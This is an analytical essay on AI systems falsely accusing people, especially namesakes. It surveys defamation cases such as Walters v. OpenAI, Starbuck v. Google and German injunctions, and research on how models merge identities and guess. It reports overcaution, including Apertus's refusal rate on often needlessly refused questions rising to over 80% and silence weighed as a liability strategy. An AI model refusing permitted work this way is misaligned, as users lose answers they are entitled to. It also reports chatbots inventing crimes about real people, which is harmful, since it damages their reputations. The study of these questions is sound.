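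This did not mean the hairdresser had won. According to the summary *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd*, the jury could not agree on whether reasonable readers would think the report referred to him, and it valued his damages at one farthing, a quarter of a penny. Lord Justice du Parcq, one of the appeal judges, explained that reasonable readers know a district may contain two people with the same name, and that a jury should assume they notice any details that don't fit the plaintiff. A "careful and precise" publisher may therefore avoid losing, but only if the published report itself is precise, because evidence that the reporter took care behind the scenes is no defence.

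The Spectator (1939) complained that newspapers would now have to describe every Mr Jones so fully that nobody could confuse him with any other. The Express had already printed an age and a district. Adding "barman", or the name of the street where the bigamist lived, would have ruled out the hairdresser. British court reporters still routinely print a defendant's age and address, and often an occupation, partly to protect their newspapers from suits by namesakes. Publishing the address reduces the privacy of defendants and their families.

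Leaving out the name does not fully protect a publisher either. In *Morgan v Odhams Press* (1971), the House of Lords held that an article can defame someone it does not name if readers with special knowledge would reasonably connect it with that person. The lower court had required the text to contain a "key or pointer" to the plaintiff. One of the Law Lords called that limit artificial in the judgment reproduced in vLex's *Morgan v Odhams Press Ltd*.

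### Fault and offers of amends

Two weeks after the Newstead ruling, an MP asked the Attorney General about it in Parliament. He replied that the committee reviewing defamation law had suspended its work because of the war (Hansard, 1939). The Defamation Act 1952 eventually gave careful publishers who had defamed someone innocently a defence if they offered a correction and an apology and the person refused. Under the Defamation Act 1996, which replaced that scheme, the offer must also include compensation. The defence fails if the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false and that readers were likely to take it as referring to the claimant. Since the Defamation Act 2013, claimants in England and Wales must also show that the statement has caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to.

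In the United States, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) required public officials suing for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court soon extended this rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it ruled that states may not hold publishers liable to private individuals without some fault, usually at least negligence.

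An American Harold Newstead would therefore have to show that the newspaper had been careless, for instance because the reporter knew of the hairdresser and still left out the barman's occupation. The paediatrician is a private person, so he would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent in attributing the surgeon's suspension to him. Courts have hardly begun to consider negligence over mistaken identity in cases about AI models, but they have experience of it from suits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In one such suit, a jury found a background check company negligent for not requiring a middle name.

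### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit did not concern embezzlement or involve Walters. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

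One ground was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had replied that it could not open his link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before. He checked the accusation, found it false and did not publish it.

The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to offer ChatGPT to the public knowing that it could make things up. The court thought this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which reviews the Georgia decision, notes that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. He had also suffered no financial loss.

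Riehl's disbelief would have mattered less in England. In *Hough v London Express* (1940), Lord Goddard reasoned that a discreditable claim about someone defames them even if it is told to a friend who knows it is untrue.

The embezzlement accusation against Walters was fabricated, so the case did not address how carefully a developer must tell two people apart. Attributing one person's record to another could be harder to defend than a fabrication. Although a developer can't foresee every false accusation a model might invent, it can expect a search for a common name to return several people's records.

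### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly produced about him between August and October 2025. They included accusations of rape, a conviction for violating a restraining order and a guilty plea after a shooting. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented the accusations and the sources it cited for them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case but did not argue that any of the statements were true.

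On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused. Like the judge in Keene's case, she had to take the allegations as true, and she asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, a low standard even by American norms. Some of his evidence may not survive a trial. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, but his source for both claims is the AI's own output, and a model that invents convictions could have invented those claims too. Adams thought the claims could be true and left the question for later.

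Starbuck's complaints to Google are a stronger part of the case. He had raised the problem publicly in December 2023, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The parties agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that he was a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Adams reasoned that the people responsible for the AI's output might have read the letters and done nothing. If Starbuck proves that, Google could no longer defend itself, as OpenAI did, on the ground that it had no way of knowing the answers would be false.

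The same reasoning would apply to a namesake. If the paediatrician sent a developer his own licence number and the surgeon's, the developer would find it harder to call the next false answer an innocent mistake. But the paediatrician would first have to learn about the false accusation.

### Two German injunctions

German courts can order someone to stop violating another's rights without finding them at fault. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court issued such an order against Google on behalf of two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026).

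When somebody typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services after phone calls that had not taken place, and frequent changes of name. It linked the publishers to other companies, but according to a sworn statement they had no connection with those companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers.

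Google argued that it was only a search engine. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation on a page it links to. The court held that this protection did not cover the Overview, because Google's AI had written and organised it and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google told The Decoder that its Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but the pages before the court did not contain the damaging connection. Oxford Law Blogs describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as novel.

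Three of the court's reasons would apply equally to a suspended surgeon and his namesake.

- Google could have compared the Overview with the pages it relied on. It did not need to contact the people who wrote those pages.
- Readers had no reason to open the links, because the Overview was a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. If everyone had to check every link, the court added, the feature would lose much of its use.
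- Nobody else could be held to account. The owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation, so the publishers could not sue them for it.

The court also put the burden of proof on Google for factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. Google produced complaints from customer review sites, but the court held that anonymous reviews did not show the claims were true. The publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden and they had offered no evidence against it.

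The injunction is interim and awards no damages, but each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. A Google spokesperson called the errors "specific and narrow" and announced an appeal, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

A ruling from Aachen is closer to the mother's question about Dr. Miller. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who was a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him what Google showed for a search of his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an Overview, attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment court cases. All of them concerned another former university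 professor.

The doctor wrote to Google that day to explain the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it maintained that position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. The regional court then banned the false statements by interim injunction, as Schebitz (2026) reported on 8 October in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*. That was six weeks after the doctor's first complaint, a long wait for someone applying for jobs, even though it is fast for a court.

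### The European duty of accuracy

People in the European Union and Norway can also rely on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules protect people, not companies, so they cover the Aachen doctor but not the Munich publishers.

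A libel claimant must show that somebody else received the false statement, but the accuracy principle also covers data that an organisation merely holds. A European regulator could therefore act on files like the terrorist alerts that TransUnion held but never sent to lenders.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the accusation and adjust its model.

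ChatGPT appears to have invented the accusation against Holmen, since nobody has identified a murderer it confused him with. The correct details made the accusation worse, because anyone who knew his family would have recognised him. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that a warning about possible errors does not satisfy a legal duty to be accurate. No regulator appears to have published a decision on the complaint.

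The accuracy principle is hard for developers to follow because correcting one fact inside a trained model is difficult. In an earlier complaint, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking everything ChatGPT might say about him. The regulation allows a company to erase inaccurate data instead of correcting it, so filtering out a complainant's name might come closer to compliance than leaving the error in place. But the filter would also remove true statements about him and possibly about his namesakes.

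### When a disclaimer helps

General warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters* because the court knew what Riehl had seen, what ChatGPT had told him during the conversation and how he had reacted. In *Starbuck*, Google could not yet show who had seen which warning, so the Delaware Superior Court declined to consider its disclaimers at this stage. The judge in Keene's case did the same. Google lost in Munich after arguing at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly.

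The courts applied different laws, but the facts also differed. Riehl was an experienced user who received warnings about the very task he had set, while the Munich searchers got a confident "Yes". A mother who asks about Dr. Miller and gets a confident account of his suspension is in much the same position as the Munich searchers, even if small print warns that AI can make mistakes. She most needs to know that the suspended Dr. Miller may be somebody else, and such a warning leaves that out. A sentence giving the surgeon's state and specialty would be closer to the precision that du Parcq recommended to newspapers.

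### Silence or careful matching

A developer that refuses to discuss misconduct makes no accusation that could lose it a libel suit, and none of these rules lets the surgeon's next patient sue it for withholding a true answer. Search Engine Journal expects companies to respond to the Munich ruling by hedging, softening their answers or leaving out businesses they can't verify. In its view, liability makes AI answers more careful but not necessarily more accurate.

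*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that liability is one of the main ways for the public to demand accuracy. Developers also want to sell useful answers. If checking a licence number is cheap and prevents most mistakes, a developer that does so can keep customers that a competitor would lose by staying silent.

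Both effects are real, and their relative strength depends on what a check costs. Suppose a developer earns 1 cent per answer about someone's record, one answer in 1,000 accuses the wrong person, and one in 10,000 of those mistakes leads to a legal claim. If a claim costs $50,000, the expected legal cost is half a cent per answer. Suppose also that careful matching prevents 90% of the mistakes. The table shows the developer's profit per answer, in cents, at two prices for a claim and two for a check. All the figures are invented.

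| Cost of a claim | Cost of a check | Profit without checking | Profit with checking | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.2 cents | 0.5 | 0.75 | Check, then answer |
| $200,000 | 0.2 cents | −1 | 0.6 | Check, then answer |
| $50,000 | 1 cent | 0.5 | −0.05 | Answer without checking |
| $200,000 | 1 cent | −1 | −0.2 | Stay silent |

When checks are cheap, a developer does best financially by checking, even at the lower cost per claim. When checks are expensive, a fourfold increase in the cost of claims shifts the developer's best choice from careless answers straight to silence. Checks on doctors are probably cheap because medical boards publish licence numbers, while a court file that gives only a name is expensive to check. These calculations leave out damage to the developer's reputation and patients' interest in a true answer, so the most profitable choice may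 not be the best one.

How much a developer gains from checking identity carefully depends partly on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, checking reduces mistakes and gives the developer a defence when one still occurs. Under the strict English rule, or in a German claim for an injunction, it helps only by preventing mistakes. A precise answer is still useful under strict rules, because readers who learn that the suspended man is a surgeon in another state are less likely to think of a paediatrician with the same name.

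Rules that depend on notice have a different weakness. They encourage the developer to fix the answer about whoever complains, and the quickest fix may be to block that person's name. People who complain have had limited leverage in the United States so far. When Starbuck sued in October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now* summarises.

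Google's conduct in the Munich case offers limited evidence of what developers do in practice. The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February 2026, but Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar Overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time the court ruled, the Overview no longer contained the accusation. It still addressed the question of scams, but with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that people mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning and gave no undertaking that the old text would not return, so the court still granted the injunction.

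## How often language models mix people up, and why

Whether the benefits of silence outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on how often a model would accuse the wrong namesake if it answered. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Researchers have studied how models come to mix people up, and measured how badly older models merged biographies, how few people current models recognise and how readily models guess. Error rates from record systems help a little in estimating what these studies leave unmeasured.

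### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

A model without web search answers from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These don't contain a separate record for each John Miller. If the training data contained fifty articles about the surgeon's suspension and one page about the paediatrician's clinic, the model will associate the name alone mostly with the surgeon. In a question about the paediatrician, the other details have to outweigh that association.

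Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study this kind of failure in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one example, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". The model associated "North Korea" so strongly with the country's leader that the word "singer" had too little effect on its answer.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data. Each data set had two groups of statements that shared some text but differed in a detail that determined the correct ending. One group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a statement from the rarer group and checked how often it supplied the more common group's ending. They divided this rate by how often the model completed the more common statements correctly. If those figures were 45% and 90%, for example, the result,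 R, would be 0.5.

R grew with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount of confusion. Going from 5 articles about the surgeon for every one about the paediatrician to 10 would do as much harm as going from 50 to 100.

Zhang and colleagues found that R also rose as the distinguishing detail got shorter relative to the shared text. It rose with the logarithm of their combined length divided by the length of the detail. In "Has Dr. John Miller, the paediatrician, ever been disciplined?", only "paediatrician" distinguishes the two doctors, and it is one word of nine, so the ratio is about 9. If the mother added the clinic and the town, the ratio would fall, and so should the risk that the model ignores what she said about him.

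More surprisingly, larger models confused the two groups more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and lose some rare distinctions as a result. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the data concerned namesakes. Larger models also store more rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models of known size on facts of varying obscurity and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A larger model is therefore more likely to have learned something about the paediatrician, but when asked about him, it might still give the surgeon's history. It isn't clear which effect is stronger for namesakes.

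Models show a similar bias towards the better-known meaning of real names. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 words that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Boeing, Tesla and Amazon. They first identified which meaning each model favoured, then asked for facts that apply to only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time when it was the one they favoured and 75% when it was not. Stating the type, as in "the company Apple", raised these figures to 99% and 85%.

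An explicit description helped, but it still failed about one time in seven when the description went against the model's preference. Asked for the birth date of the person Boeing, one model replied that Boeing was not a person. These models are now old, but the task was also easier than telling two doctors apart, because a company and its founder have much less in common.

Developers can look for this kind of error by removing a detail from the question. If deleting "the paediatrician" hardly changes the words the model is about to produce, the model is probably ignoring that detail. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, reports that a similar warning signal predicted errors with an F1 score of up to 82%. F1 is an average of precision and sensitivity that is high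 only if both are. The 2025 method also gives extra weight to the words that depend on the neglected detail.

### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Crowding out helps explain which answer a model gives, but not why it answers when it has no information about the person. Anthropic studied this in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its website for research on how models work internally. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that they could associate with a concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

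Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. When they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin to complete, outside a conversation between a user and an assistant, it guessed pickleball. When they asked the question within such a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name.

A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan instead, features associated with him activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

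When the researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed doubt.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Some "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by him too.

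None of these experiments involved namesakes. But if recognising a name is enough to suppress the model's default of not answering, the name John Miller could suppress it because one John Miller is well known, even when the user means an obscure one. The model would then answer, most easily with facts it had learned about the well-known man. A doctor with a rare name would be less likely to be confused with someone else, because the model would more often say it did not know him.

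The findings make that plausible but don't establish it. The Anthropic researchers needed quite strong interventions to get interesting effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Newer models may also work differently.

### When a search returns several people

Retrieval avoids some of these problems because the model can read the medical board's order instead of relying on memory. But a search for a name may return pages about several people who share it, and the model then has to work out which person each page is about.

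Chiang and Lee (2024) tested this step in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a title. On average, 4.6 people in Wikipedia shared each name. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages, which covered about 2.2 people of that name on average, and told a model to write an accurate biography using only those passages, with citations.

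One of the names was Dick Hanley. Llama-13b, an open model from Meta, wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the date of death to another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football.

FActScore, a standard way of scoring such biographies, breaks a text into short claims and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It checks each claim separately, so it doesn't detect the problem, and the biography of Hanley scores 100%. Checking the citations doesn't help either, since each can lead to a real page that supports the sentence.

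Chiang and Lee's measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims by the person a reader would think they describe. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and counts a claim as correct only if that person's page supports it. Suppose a biography of Dr. John Miller contains ten claims, seven true of the paediatrician and three true of the surgeon, and presents them all as facts about one man. FActScore gives it 100%, and D-FActScore gives it 70%. If the text clearly described two doctors, both scores would be 100%.

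Three human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think a biography described and how many people its facts were actually about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would see | People whose facts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
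| Tulu-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies almost always appeared to describe one person, but on average they used facts about 1.7 people. If every merged biography combined exactly two people, about 70% of Llama's biographies and 10% of ChatGPT's were mergers. If some combined three or more, the shares would be lower. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages.

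ChatGPT did better mainly because it wrote about the namesakes separately. It covered almost all the people in the passages and usually made clear that they were different. A model that did the same when asked about Dr. Miller would describe both the surgeon and the paediatrician, without accusing either of the other's misconduct.

Chiang and Lee also scored all 500 names automatically for five models. The gaps were smaller, from 1.5 points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for Llama-13b, partly because the automatic method missed some errors that people had caught. A Llama model with more than five times as many parameters had nearly the same gap, 8.4 points. It mentioned more people but still did not tell them apart.

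The most famous namesake did not dominate here, although the research on overshadowing might suggest otherwise. When a biography described only one of several people in the passages, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of cases. With two candidates, choosing at random would give 50%. Fame may therefore matter much less once a model has documents to read. The user's question may matter more, because a question about discipline will tend to bring up pages about discipline.

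All five models are now outdated, and current ones read documents far more reliably. But the test was easier than an ordinary web search in one respect, because Wikipedia's titles often label the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", and the models could see those labels. A news story about a suspended Dr. Miller may share only a name and hospital with the paediatrician's page. Bing and Google also allegedly mixed other people's details into their biographies of Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac, so the problem was not limited to small open models.

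The gap between these scores doesn't measure the rate of false accusations. Most merged facts are harmless, such as the wrong school or birth year. Someone else's suspension would be the only claim the paediatrician cared about, but it would lower the score of a twenty-claim biography by only 5 points.

Some newer tools check whether a name is ambiguous before they retrieve anything else. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that turns an expert's published work into instructions for AI agents. The tool runs a web search and asks a model whether the name could refer to several notable people, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If it could, the program stops unless the user chooses one.

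### How few people models recognise

Most people are not in Wikipedia, and a model without search has learned little about them. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured this with a score they call NameRank. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, including researchers, prizewinners, software projects and company founders. In each question, they gave a name and a short description of the person's role and field, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

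Another model judged the answers. It counted a person as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. A person's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognised them. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so even low scores above that usually reflect real knowledge.

| Group | NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
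| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| People listed as authors of the report on GPT-5 | 0.09 |

The last group helped to build one of the world's best-known AI models, but most of them appear in public text mainly as names on a long list. In the amount written about them, a paediatrician with a page on a clinic's website is probably closer to this group than to the researchers, who typically had hundreds or thousands of citations. A model working from memory therefore cannot correctly answer most questions about private individuals.

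NameRank doesn't show how often models confuse namesakes. Its questions supply the person's role and field, which helps to prevent confusion, and a refusal scores zero, just like a biography of the wrong person. A score of 0.09 could mean that the other 91% of models admitted ignorance, that they all described somebody else, or some mix of the two. Li and Shi have released the models' answers, so somebody could count the namesakes among the failures, but the count would cover only questions that came with a description.

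The earlier study by Li suggests that sharing a name does affect recognition. Among 345 computer scientists, after allowing for citations, models recognised those with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time and those with uniquely spelled names 44.6% of the time. Models recognised Eric Mitchell, who led the work on a widely used method for training models, only 57% of the time. Li suggests that this is because a film director and other people with the same name dominate web results for it.

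The difference could have other causes. Researchers with common East Asian names may publish more in languages or places that training data covers poorly. Among computer science faculty, Li and Shi found average scores of 0.64 in the United States and 0.33 in China, and at least part of such gaps comes from how much English text there is about a person's work. Low recognition also does not necessarily lead to false accusations, because a model may admit that it doesn't know a person rather than describe a namesake.

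Li also found that 59 of the 345 researchers, or 17%, had exactly the same name as another researcher with at least 100 citations at a different institution. The true share is probably higher, because he had already tried to leave out the names most likely to be shared. Even his database of publications credited two of the computer scientists, Yan Jiao and Xinming Wang, with about 45,000 citations each that belonged to namesakes in other fields.

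Li and Shi found evidence against relying on a model's own report that it recognises a person when deciding whether to let it answer. They asked models which of two names they recognised better and compared the rankings with what each model had shown it knew. The rankings followed how widely known a name was among all the models (a correlation of about 0.6), but had almost no relation to the individual model's own record on the people it did know. A model asked whether it recognises Dr. John Miller may therefore be responding to how familiar the name is in general.

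### Guessing and refusing

Models vary widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answers wrongly or declines to answer. On the hardest facts in Li's test, the rate was 98% to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%, and Google's small Gemma models were between 89% and 97%.

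Newer models still differ widely on the same measure, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calls the "hallucination rate". Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The questions were about general facts, not misconduct.

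A high guessing rate does little damage on subjects that a model knows well. If a is the share of questions it answers correctly and g is its guessing rate, the share it gets wrong is

(1 − a)g.

A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. For obscure people, a model knows almost none of the answers, so its error rate is close to its rate of wrong guesses. If it knows 9% of the answers, the figure in the GPT-5 paper, a model that guesses wrong on 4% of the rest would be wrong on 3.6% of all questions, and one that guesses wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong on 54%. The two tests are too different for these figures to be forecasts, but they show why guessing matters more for a private doctor than for a Nobel laureate.

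A wrong answer about a person is not always an accusation. A model that guesses whether Dr. Miller has been disciplined may well guess that he hasn't. That error could harm the surgeon's next patient, but not the paediatrician.

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report a more relevant test of their own open model, Apertus 1.5, developed by a group of Swiss research institutions. Before its release in October 2026, they checked by hand whether it would defame private people. They used a two-stage prompt to see whether it would go along with a lawsuit that did not exist, and looked for biographies with enough correct detail to identify a real person but false claims about that person's life.

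The model refused the vast majority of requests for biographies. The biographies it did write came with disclaimers or did not clearly identify a real person. It rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time in English, German, French and Italian. It was less reliable in Serbian, which the developers included as a language with little training data, so a doctor's protection may depend on the language of the question.

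Xu and colleagues do not give the number of people tested or the rate of failures. An invented lawsuit tests whether a model accepts fabricated accusations, not whether it confuses two people. Apertus might reject a lawsuit that never happened but still accept a namesake's real court judgment as the person's own.

Apertus also became much more likely to refuse questions in general during training. On a set of difficult questions that models often refuse unnecessarily, the smaller version's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger version's from 2.9% to 67.6%. The developers note that some of those questions deserve a refusal, so only the increase is meaningful. A model that refuses this often will make few accusations whether or not it can tell people apart. Apertus's good result on defamation is therefore better evidence that silence prevents accusations than that the model identifies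 people correctly.

### What record matching adds

Nobody has measured how often models confuse namesakes in questions about misconduct, and a rate borrowed from background checks would be only a stand-in. The Florida fingerprint study is the best candidate because it included people with clean records. Its name check wrongly flagged 5.5% of them. Everyone in the New Jersey study by Lageson and Stewart already had a record, and the sanctions-list alerts at TransUnion concerned an extremely rare offence, so neither is much help in estimating the rate for a typical doctor.

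The arithmetic of record matching also applies to language models. A matching name is weaker evidence of identity when the name is common, and a larger share of accusations are false when the offence is rare.

Checking a match again should also help models. Florida's clerks caught nearly all the false matches by comparing details already on their screens. A model can make the same comparison if the pages contain such details, and the models in *When Names Cross Scripts* did far better on identical names when they could read the sources.

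Florida's software had a birth date for every applicant, while the mother gives a model only a name, which makes a false match more likely. But the model can read about a doctor's specialty, hospital and town, none of which was part of the Florida name check. It can also ask a question or decline to answer.

The sources also differ. A criminal index lists offenders whether or not anyone has written about them. On the web, a suspension may produce a board order, several news stories and copies on other sites, while an ordinary career produces very little. A search for "John Miller" could therefore return mostly pages about the suspended surgeon, even if other John Millers work in medicine.

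A model may also give different answers to the same question, while a database gives the same result each time for the same search. A database's report usually includes the details behind the match, but a model may leave out the surgeon's middle name or state when it condenses several pages into a sentence. The 5.5% figure is therefore not an estimate for models, and it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

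### A low and a high estimate

It is still possible to give a rough range for how often models mix people up when answering one well-defined kind of question. Suppose a user gives a model with web search only the full name of an American doctor and asks whether the doctor has been disciplined. The doctor has a clean record, so the model is wrong if it reports a namesake's discipline as this doctor's.

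Four things have to happen, and the estimate multiplies their probabilities. Each one assumes that the earlier ones have already happened.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Another doctor with the same name has a public disciplinary order | 0.5% | 10% |
| The search finds that order | 30% | 90% |
| The model answers as if there were only one such doctor | 5% | 60% |
| The answer includes the namesake's discipline | 50% | 90% |
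| **All four** | **0.004%** | **4.9%** |

The low figure for the first step assumes that one doctor in five has a single namesake in the profession, close to Li's 17% for researchers, and that 2.5% of doctors have a public order. The high figure assumes that each doctor has two namesakes and that 5% have an order. The 2.5% and 5% are guesses.

The second step is also a guess, and depends on how well a search engine covers the medical boards' websites. The third step uses the range of guessing rates from Artificial Analysis, rounded. These rates are a weak substitute because they describe models answering from memory, while the model here has several pages to read. In the fourth step, the 50% reflects Chiang and Lee's finding that models chose the best-known namesake about half the time. The 90% allows for the influence of a question that asks specifically about discipline.

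The result is between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 21. The top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows. Both ends are rather extreme, since each requires all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

Most of these doctors are safe because they have no namesake who has been disciplined. For the paediatrician, that first step has already happened, so his risk each time somebody asks about him is the product of the probabilities of the other three steps, which is between 0.75% and 49%. An average over all doctors would hide this, because the same few with disciplined namesakes bear nearly all of the risk.

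The mother also needs to know what share of accusations are false. Suppose users ask about 100,000 randomly chosen doctors, and the model correctly reports half of the genuine orders.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with an order | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| True reports of discipline | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| False reports about doctors with clean records | about 4 | about 4,600 |
| Share of reports that are false | 0.3% | 65% |

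For comparison, half of the flags that Florida's clerks reviewed were false, and so were about 2.5% of the flags they let stand. Both figures lie within this range, so they don't narrow it much. If people ask mostly about doctors they already have reason to suspect, more of the reports will be true.

The estimate covers only this kind of question. It excludes fabricated suspensions, as well as accusations that appear in general biographies when nobody has asked about misconduct. It also assumes that the user doesn't describe the person. If a mother mentions that her Dr. Miller is a paediatrician, the model can use that detail to reject the surgeon's record, though it might not.

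Measuring the third and fourth steps would be fairly cheap. Researchers could use medical boards' registers to find 300 pairs of doctors with the same name, one disciplined and one not, and ask several models about the one with the clean record. If a model wrongly attributed misconduct to 5% of the doctors with clean records, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points; at 50%, it would be about 6 points. Either result would rule out most of the present range for doctors like the paediatrician.

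## Developers' rules on named people and the cost of silence

A model that refuses every question about misconduct will accuse almost nobody. Some developers already instruct their models to withhold certain information about people, and the reasons they publish mostly concern privacy. But a rule meant to keep true facts private may not suit cases where a model attaches a true fact to the wrong person.

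### OpenAI's rule on private information

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids them to give out "private or sensitive information about people", even if it is available somewhere online. Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override this rule. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, models should provide facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed, and they should cite sources for personal data when possible. The first draft contained the same sentence about private information, which Virtualization Review (2024) quoted in May 2024.

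OpenAI illustrates the rule with examples. A model should give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. It should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, and refusing counts as a violation. It should not collect the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, even if they have leaked online. But if a user uploads a directory of former students, the model may turn it into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already has the information. By the same reasoning, a mother who pasted in a medical board's order could get a summary of it, though the summary wouldn't tell her whether the order concerned her son's doctor.

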